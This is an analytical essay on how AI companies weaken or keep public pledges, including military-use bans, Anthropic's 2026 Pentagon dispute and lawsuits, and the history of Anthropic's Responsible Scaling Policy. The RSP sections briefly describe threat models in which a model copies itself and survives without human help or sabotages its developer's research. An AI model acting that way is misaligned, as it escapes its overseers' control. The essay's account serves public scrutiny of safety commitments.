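A company that drops a specific ban will probably face bad headlines, while one that promised only to be responsible will face none. Companies can learn from this to write vaguer pledges, and outsiders who punish every deletion may encourage them to. It is probably best to give a company credit for a specific ban while it lasts and to treat vague promises as worth little from the start.

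A saved copy of a policy can show that a company removed a ban, but not whether the company ever enforced it. OpenAI's old language left questions about how the company intended to enforce it. The new language did too, according to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, who spoke to The Intercept in January 2024.

### Exceptions that leave the ban in place

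Meta lets anyone download its Llama models under a licence that requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. The policy prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", among other things. On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta extended the permission to several close US allies, and in 2025 to more countries in Europe and Asia.

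The licence terms for Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, still banned military use. Meta makes an exception for users it has approved, but it announced this in a blog post and did not write it into the policy, so someone who read only the licence would not know about the exception.

Keeping the ban let Meta object to military uses it had not approved. Days before Clegg's announcement, news had emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta called such use unauthorised and contrary to its policy, which it could not have done if it had deleted the ban for everyone. The benefit was mostly rhetorical, however, because Meta cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, and the Chinese military is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence.

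An exception lifts a ban for fewer customers than a deletion does. OpenAI's deletion applied to every armed force in the countries it serves, whereas Meta chose which governments to exempt. But exceptions are harder for outsiders to track, because the text of the ban doesn't change when the company grants one. Outsiders must find each announcement and work out whom it covers.

Anthropic's exceptions raise this problem more sharply, though it never had a flat ban on military use. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited customers from designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons, and businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications". An army could have used Claude to help with its training manuals without breaking either rule. When governments became customers, Anthropic therefore had less to remove from its policy, and it added an exception clause to accommodate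 them.

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from June 2024, announced "a set of contractual exceptions" for selected agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of possible military action. Anthropic said all its other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking and the design or use of weapons.

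The announcement made the change public, but the date on the policy itself was misleading. Anthropic keeps two archived versions headed "Effective June 6, 2024". One doesn't mention government contracts, and the other has the exception clause for government customers. Both have the same list of prohibited uses. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists separate versions of the policy for 6 June and 26 June 2024. The copy with the exception is presumably the later version with the earlier date left on it, probably through a clerical error. Anyone who used the dates to tell the versions apart would have concluded that nothing had changed.

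The clause is also much wider than the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic named one permitted purpose, foreign intelligence analysis, and several bans that would stay. The clause in the policy names no permitted purpose and doesn't limit which restrictions Anthropic may adjust, so its wording would allow a contract to loosen the ban on weapons too. The limits were in a blog post and later in a help page, which Anthropic can edit more easily than a contract.

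That help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an "example" of what the company may allow, so there may be others. It then repeats that all other restrictions remain, and adds domestic surveillance to the ones it names. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the example is the only exception. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the subject of each exception, even without naming the customer.

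According to the same page, Anthropic chooses agencies by considering whether its models suit the task, what the law lets the agency do, whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards exist, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. These criteria are sensible, and most companies disclose less about their exceptions. But Anthropic does not publish how it answered these questions for any particular agency, so outsiders cannot assess its decisions.

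In the 2024 announcement, Anthropic said the exceptions applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of safeguards in its RSP. The help page still had this limit in December 2025, also hedged, with the words "at this time". By then Anthropic had released its most capable models under the stricter Level 3, so the exceptions, as written, did not cover them.

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Claude was "extensively deployed" across the Department of War and other national security agencies, for work that included intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. He also mentioned custom models for national security customers. Much of this may have needed no exception, because the general policy doesn't prohibit military use as such, but outsiders could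 not tell which parts did need one. The terms of the Pentagon contracts became public mainly because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over them that year.

Anthropic has both narrowed and expanded the wording of its published ban on weapons. The 2023 text covered anyone who would "utilize" weapons. The June 2024 policy listed actions from producing to distributing weapons but left out use, even though that month's announcement described a ban on "the design or use of weapons". A general rule against facilitating violence probably covered most of the gap. The current policy is much more detailed and prohibits customers from developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and from putting weapons on drones or other vehicles. This is the most specific wording on weapons in any version of the policy, and its removal would be easy to notice. The clause on government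 contracts still applies to the whole ban.

### Anthropic's ban on campaign targeting

Anthropic's rules on political campaigning are a better example of how it narrows a flat ban over time, because it did so publicly and in stages. The 2023 policy prohibited businesses from using Claude for political advocacy or lobbying. In June 2024 Anthropic extended the ban to all users and broadened it to cover any use of Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, this would have stopped someone from using Claude to draft a letter to a newspaper supporting a new bus lane.

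Anthropic loosened its broad ban in August 2025. It said it had made the ban broad because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect elections, but users had since complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It said it would now prohibit only deceptive or disruptive uses and those involving "voter and campaign targeting". The policy that took effect that September, as quoted by Rijo, banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

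That ban lasted until the next annual revision. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, described most of the changes as "intended to clarify existing rules". In the section "Refocusing our elections section", Anthropic wrote that it had refined its restrictions on political content in every version of the policy. The new text no longer has the ban on personalised targeting, which Anthropic had kept in 2025 as one of the narrow rules that would replace the broad one.

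Anthropic's policy no longer specifically bans a campaign from asking Claude to write each voter a different letter based on the voter's age or past donations. Other rules might still apply. Anthropic prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data", but it is unclear whether that covers a voter file bought from a data broker. Anthropic's enforcement staff must now decide this question, which the old ban had settled.

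A reasonable argument for the change is that campaigns have tailored letters and doorstep scripts to individual voters for decades, and honest persuasion does not become wrong because it fits the reader. On this view, the harm lies in deception, so a company should prohibit deception directly. The opposing argument is that a model can write a million personal appeals at almost no cost, each aimed at what a data profile suggests one person fears, and that such a campaign could do damage even if every sentence were true.

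Anthropic concentrated on deception. Its 2026 policy has a new section on deceptive political and commercial campaigns, which prohibits fake accounts, fake news outlets, hidden sponsorship and networks of websites falsely presented as independent of one another. The elections section prohibits mass automated calls or messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. Anthropic had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

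Anthropic said that its policy "already prohibited this activity" and that it had gathered the rules in the new section from several others. Having them in a single detailed list may well make them easier to enforce, and Rijo treats the rule against planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems as an addition. But anyone who concludes that the new section makes up for the lost ban on targeting is counting some old rules as new.

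Elsewhere, the update also tightened some rules and loosened others. Rijo compared the texts and found that Anthropic can now act against a customer if it "suspects" a violation, where previously it had to "learn" of one. Automatically generated news content no longer counts as a high-risk use that requires human review. Anthropic also added a statement that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", so a weapons manufacturer could presumably use Claude for payroll but not for work on its missiles.

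Because so much changed at once, journalists disagreed about the overall direction. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that the company was "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms". Rijo emphasised that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised targeting. Both described real changes, but Shanklin's description fits the timing less well, because the new policy took effect on 12 November and Americans had voted on 3 November. The old ban on targeting therefore covered the whole midterm campaign, and the new rules on deception will first apply to a national election after the midterms.

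## Restrictions written into government contracts

A company can rewrite its usage policy alone, but it needs the customer's agreement to change a restriction in a signed contract, so the restriction is harder to drop. However, a large customer can demand that the company remove the restriction as a condition of further business. The US Defense Department made this demand of Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic kept two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost the department as a customer.

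The public can rarely read such contracts, but some of Anthropic's terms came out in the lawsuits that followed. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and "offensive cyber operations". Anthropic still banned malicious hacking, though it may not count lawful military operations as such. Few readers of its help page on exceptions would have guessed that it had agreed to offensive operations.

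Lin described the Pentagon restrictions as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not directly see how the military used Claude. Anthropic's own pledge therefore depended on a promise from the Pentagon that the company had to take largely on trust.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

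On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary, exchanged draft clauses by email throughout this period. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

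Exceptions seem to have been the main issue in the final offers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest text was "framed as compromise" but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". If that is accurate, the Pentagon offered to keep the bans in the contract but add an exception clause that it controlled.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

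### How firm the two limits were

Anthropic's public argument for the weapons limit was mostly about the current state of AI and its guardrails. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that AI systems "today" are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". He had also offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

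Amodei's reasoning makes this limit a temporal hedge in effect, even if the contract banned the use outright. Anthropic could drop the limit once it judged its models reliable enough, without contradicting anything he had written. He named no test or error rate for reliability, so the company would decide when its models were reliable enough.

Amodei defended the surveillance limit on principle, calling mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". More capable models would strengthen this objection, because he feared that AI could combine scattered records of people's movements, browsing and associations into a full picture of anyone's life. He added that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up". An updated law would presumably restrict the surveillance itself, so Anthropic's limit would become unnecessary, but the surveillance it forbids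 would still not be allowed.

The two justifications overlapped more in private. Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a practical reason for the surveillance limit: Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarised the company's position as a claim that Claude was "not ready" for safe use in either role. A company negotiating with a customer may prefer to talk about technical faults, which cause less offence than moral objections. Still, if Anthropic ever wanted to relax the surveillance limit, it could say that the technical reasons no longer applied.

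Both limits were narrow. The surveillance limit did not cover foreigners or the targeted monitoring of individual Americans, and the weapons limit did not cover systems that keep a human involved. During the negotiations, the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic may even have been open to exceptions. According to Michael, its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get one authorised. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but Michael cited it as evidence that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and the complaint became part of the case for the designation. A flat ban would have been stricter but would not have required officers to seek the company's approval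 during an operation.

### The designation in court

One of the two laws that Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Because each law has its own route for appeal, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond first, and had gone beyond what the supply chain law allows. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin thought Michael's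 "very close" email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

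The judges worried about somewhat different dangers. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Katsas's concern about Claude's "design" seems to extend to changes that Anthropic might make before delivery, which are harder to rule out. A problem with this reasoning is that it counts a sincere pledge against the company that makes it, because the more firmly a supplier believes in its limits, the more reason the government has to suspect that it built them into the product.

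*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear it.

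At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in the other. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with the company. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' defence work. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits, and Lin wrote that it is free to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory in court would not put the two restrictions back into a Pentagon contract.

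### What OpenAI agreed to

A few hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts. OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses two years earlier. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also published several of the contract's clauses, which readers could compare with the red lines.

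The clauses in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon were weaker. They let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". One clause prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this clause doesn't prohibit it where no such requirement exists. The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints.

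The surveillance wording also left a gap for data that agencies buy. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune that US agencies can legally buy large amounts of data about Americans from brokers. If they then use AI to analyse it, he said, they may in effect be conducting mass surveillance.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract. Under the new text, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered", as quoted by TechRadar.

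The amended clause is broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it covers domestic surveillance in general, not only mass surveillance. However, Tech Policy Press asked how the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" apply to information about Americans that an agency collects incidentally in a large dataset. An analyst who searches such a dataset for foreign suspects could learn a lot about Americans without setting out to track them. The amendment still shows the value of publishing contract terms, since critics found a serious gap within days and the parties closed at least part of it.

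OpenAI described a further protection that none of the pledges in usage policies had. It said that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if the government later relaxes them. If Congress tightens the law, the Pentagon has to obey the new version anyway. But such a clause also preserves any gaps in those laws and policies on the day of signing, which is why the separate amendment on purchased data mattered.

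The clauses that OpenAI published don't clearly fix the law as of a particular date. Only one gives a version date. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as of 25 January 2023, but only for a requirement to test such systems before deployment, not for any rule on human control. Other clauses refer to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives", which would normally mean whatever applies when the Pentagon uses the system. The surveillance clauses name the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the acts' titles and don't exclude later amendments. Unless an unpublished part of the contract settles the matter, OpenAI has claimed more protection than the contract's text supports.

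OpenAI relies on technical controls as well. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety software, and security-cleared employees help oversee their use. It should therefore have a better chance than Anthropic had of noticing a breach, and could then end the contract. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the contract doesn't allow. That argument is plausible for a drone that has lost its connection, but less so for a weapon that stays online.

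It is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted these controls, because a supplier that runs its own filters could block a lawful use more easily than one whose limits are only written in the contract. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned that Anthropic might embed restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI had disclosed its filters, which may be why the Pentagon accepted them. The Pentagon may also have cared most about having the words "all lawful purposes" in the contract.

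The Pentagon has also turned to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Hegseth's January order covered every contract for AI services, so Google's and xAI's contracts presumably allow any lawful use too, or will once the Pentagon renews them. He told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The order does not show whether Google or xAI negotiated limits like OpenAI's. Google no longer has a published promise against weapons work that would require it to ask for them.

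### Should the law or the supplier set the limits?

The government argues that it is accountable for military decisions in a way Anthropic is not, because voters elect the president and Congress, and courts can review what the military does. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, who wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to check several private rulebooks before carrying out a lawful order. People can also disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance or a "fully autonomous" weapon, and a supplier might raise such a disagreement during a war.

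Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If Parnell is right, the only practical effect of Anthropic's two clauses would have been to give a private company a say in interpreting the rules.

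The companies can answer that refusing to sell a product for one purpose does not stop the government from pursuing that purpose. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. A developer may also know more than its customer about how its model fails. A developer that believes its model would pick the wrong targets has a good reason to refuse, even when the use is legal.

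What counts as "lawful" can also change, because some of the rules on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" without fixing the rules at a date in effect lets the customer change the limits later. Parnell's assurance also describes what the military wanted in February 2026, much as Altman's 2023 remarks about GPT-5 described OpenAI's plans at the time. If the Pentagon had no interest in either use, it would have given up little by agreeing to the two clauses.

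The government's case is strongest when the military can't easily replace a supplier, because a refusal to sell then works almost like a veto. It was weaker here because OpenAI was ready to step in the same day. It also justifies ending a contract better than it justifies Hegseth's subsequent order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

### A first test in public

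Anthropic kept its two limits through a severe first test. Scientific American reported that an administration official had told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price". Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The eventual cost is harder to judge. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen, while Lin credited her injunction with preventing much of the harm. But Amodei had to decide in February whether to keep the limits, before any court had stepped in.

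Anthropic kept the weapons limit as firmly as the surveillance limit, although its reasons for the weapons limit were more temporary. It could have announced that its newest model was reliable enough to drop that limit, or accepted the Pentagon's exceptions and told the public that the bans were still in place. It did neither, which is good evidence that it meant both limits at the time. This is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do once it considers its models reliable, because Amodei has already explained why the weapons limit might then be unnecessary.

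The test also provides little evidence about Anthropic's other pledges. In private negotiations, the company had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon, and it weakened the pause commitment in its RSP in the same month as its public refusal. The two limits it defended were the ones it considered most important and the ones the public knew about. After Amodei's statement, giving them up would have damaged the company's standing with the employees and customers who believed him, a risk it did not face with the restrictions it gave up privately.

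Michael's email of 4 March did not lead to a deal, and the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Anthropic has kept its promise not to supply the two uses, but whether the Pentagon pursues either of them with AI now depends on the law and on its contracts with other companies. If there had been a deal, both sides might have claimed success, and outsiders would have had to judge it from the clauses the two sides chose to release.

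## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demands. The promise had always included an exception for dangerous rivals, which Anthropic widened in 2024 but never used. Instead, it withdrew the promise under its general power to amend the policy, which it could use regardless of what rivals were doing.

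### Version 1.0: pausing when safety falls behind

Anthropic built the first RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

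Each level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed containment measures, which mainly protect a model's weights from theft, before it trained a model at that level. It needed deployment measures, such as automated detection of misuse, before it released one.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale ever outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the promise also covered models made more capable without larger training runs. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

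Anthropic promoted the pause commitment, calling it "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government proposals. The launch announcement was a little softer, stating that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling got ahead of safety. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, later described the old pledges as "implied unilateral commitments". That description fits the announcement better than the policy, which explicitly committed Anthropic to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the containment measures.

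In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The exception, as quoted by Williams and Freund, applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example when "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful in the defence. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case public as far as possible. Competition from a commercial rival with mediocre safeguards would not have met these conditions.

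### Version 2.0: a wider exception

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced the whole document with version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which made the pause more practical. The company would track a model's abilities during training and compare them with those of any model that needed ASL-3 security but did not yet have it. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It also promised to warn staff that pauses might happen and to run exercises for incidents, including a pause in training.

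Anthropic rewrote the exception in a footnote to the policy's rule on amendments. The new exception applied if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, "without implementing measures equivalent to the Required Safeguards". The developer's actions also had to "pose a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

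If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly in making a case to the ..." for regulation that would reduce that risk to acceptable levels.

This exception was much easier to meet. The 2023 example was a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, but now a careless competitor might be enough. Under the old clause Anthropic would have consulted governments before acting, whereas the new clause only required it to lobby one government. The reasoning had also changed. Anthropic still measured some of the danger of its models against what people could do with 2023-level online resources, so a rival's release could not change that threshold. But a rival's conduct could now lower the safeguards that the threshold required, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 footnote.

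In the same document, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. Anthropic opened the changelog by assuring readers that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog describes eleven notable changes but omits the wider exception, which was therefore a silent change by the definition used here.

### Smaller amendments before the first test

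With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and admitted to "a small number of instances where we fell short". One evaluation finished three days late. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy, although the old text could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one risk area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

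Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk, and outsiders would probably not have learned of them if it had not disclosed them. But the results of these tests were meant to trigger a pause. If a test understates what a model can do, the model could cross a threshold unnoticed, and the promise to pause would have no effect. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policies more flexible. It may have been right about flexibility, but that conclusion is also convenient for a company that has just missed its own requirements.

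Version 2.0 also loosened one trigger for a pause and added another. The ability to act and replicate autonomously had been one of the two ways to reach ASL-3. It became a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would not automatically require them. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it no longer thought these abilities needed ASL-3 protection at the levels it had first considered. The new trigger was a threshold for models that could automate AI research.

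Anthropic also promised in 2023 to stay one safety level ahead, a commitment that lasted about eighteen months. It had said it could not define every future level in advance, and compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore committed to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In the launch announcement, it also promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before reaching ASL-3.

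Anthropic dropped the commitment on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. It explained that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is reasonable, because a model might be dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. Still, Anthropic dropped the commitment less than two months before it first needed ASL-3 safeguards, when it would have had to keep it.

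Anthropic did some of what it had promised. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a higher threshold for weapons, covering models that could substantially help a state programme, and split the threshold for AI research into two. But Anthropic had not written the ASL-4 safeguards. It planned to add more about them "in a future update", and promised to describe the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. In February 2026 the higher levels were still, in Anthropic's words, "largely undefined".

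Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped the commitment in the changelog at the back of the policy. The summary on its web page of RSP updates mentions only the replacement, "a general commitment to reevaluate our Capability Thresholds", so someone who read only the summary would not have learned that an earlier commitment had ended.

The next amendment, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025 and reduced the insider threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. Under version 2.0, the standard had to deal with "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a foreign state had compromised. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It therefore left out the employees best placed to steal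 a model, though it still covered insiders without such access.

Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protection. Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" and explained it in detail. Its main worry about weapons at this level was that many people might gain access to an unguarded model, which it thought they were more likely to do by tricking the model than by stealing it. Few employees were capable of stealing one. The danger it foresaw from automated research was that AI systems would sabotage the company's work, which generally did not involve theft.

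These arguments are plausible, and Anthropic published them before the release. But it had an obvious interest in a standard it could meet that week. It has not said whether its security would have met the old wording, so outsiders can't tell whether the amendment corrected a badly drafted footnote or prevented a delay.

The release was the closest Anthropic came to having to keep its promise to pause. Anthropic could not rule out that the new model had crossed the threshold for weapons, and its rules required it to act as if it had. It put the safeguards in place and released the model, so it never had to pause. Anthropic later credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. If that is right, the promise improved safety even though it never stopped work.

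### Version 3.0: plans, recommendations and goals

Anthropic released the third version in February 2026 and called it "a comprehensive rewrite". It dropped the earlier policy's opening sentence, a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also dropped the rules on pausing training and deleting weights, the exercises for incidents, and a promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

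Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do. It recommends the other measures to all companies, including itself, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is wider for more dangerous models. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and also expects to meet the industry standard. For models that could help expert teams make new and worse weapons, it recommends that developers be able to resist even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about level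 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

Anthropic weakened its promise of stronger safeguards later, but Williams and Freund point out that it did not lower any it already had in place. Under the old policy, it would start from demanding safeguards and lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from modest ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

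An appendix describes three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour would add to Anthropic's duties.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must be sure of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
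| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

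The first two scenarios preserve a duty to pause, but neither covers the situation that most worried Anthropic, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead, as the first scenario requires, and its competitors are not all careful, as the second requires. A single careless company is enough to rule out the second scenario. The duty is therefore weakest when competition is closest, which follows from Anthropic's view that a pause achieves little if others carry on.

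Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it had removed. One is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant further risk. Each report must describe the dangers that remain after Anthropic's safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify them. The company also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk already posed by other developers' models.

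If that comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. These requirements resemble the duties attached to the 2024 exception, except that the Trust can now block a decision that rests on this argument. Under version 2.2, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust before lowering a safeguard.

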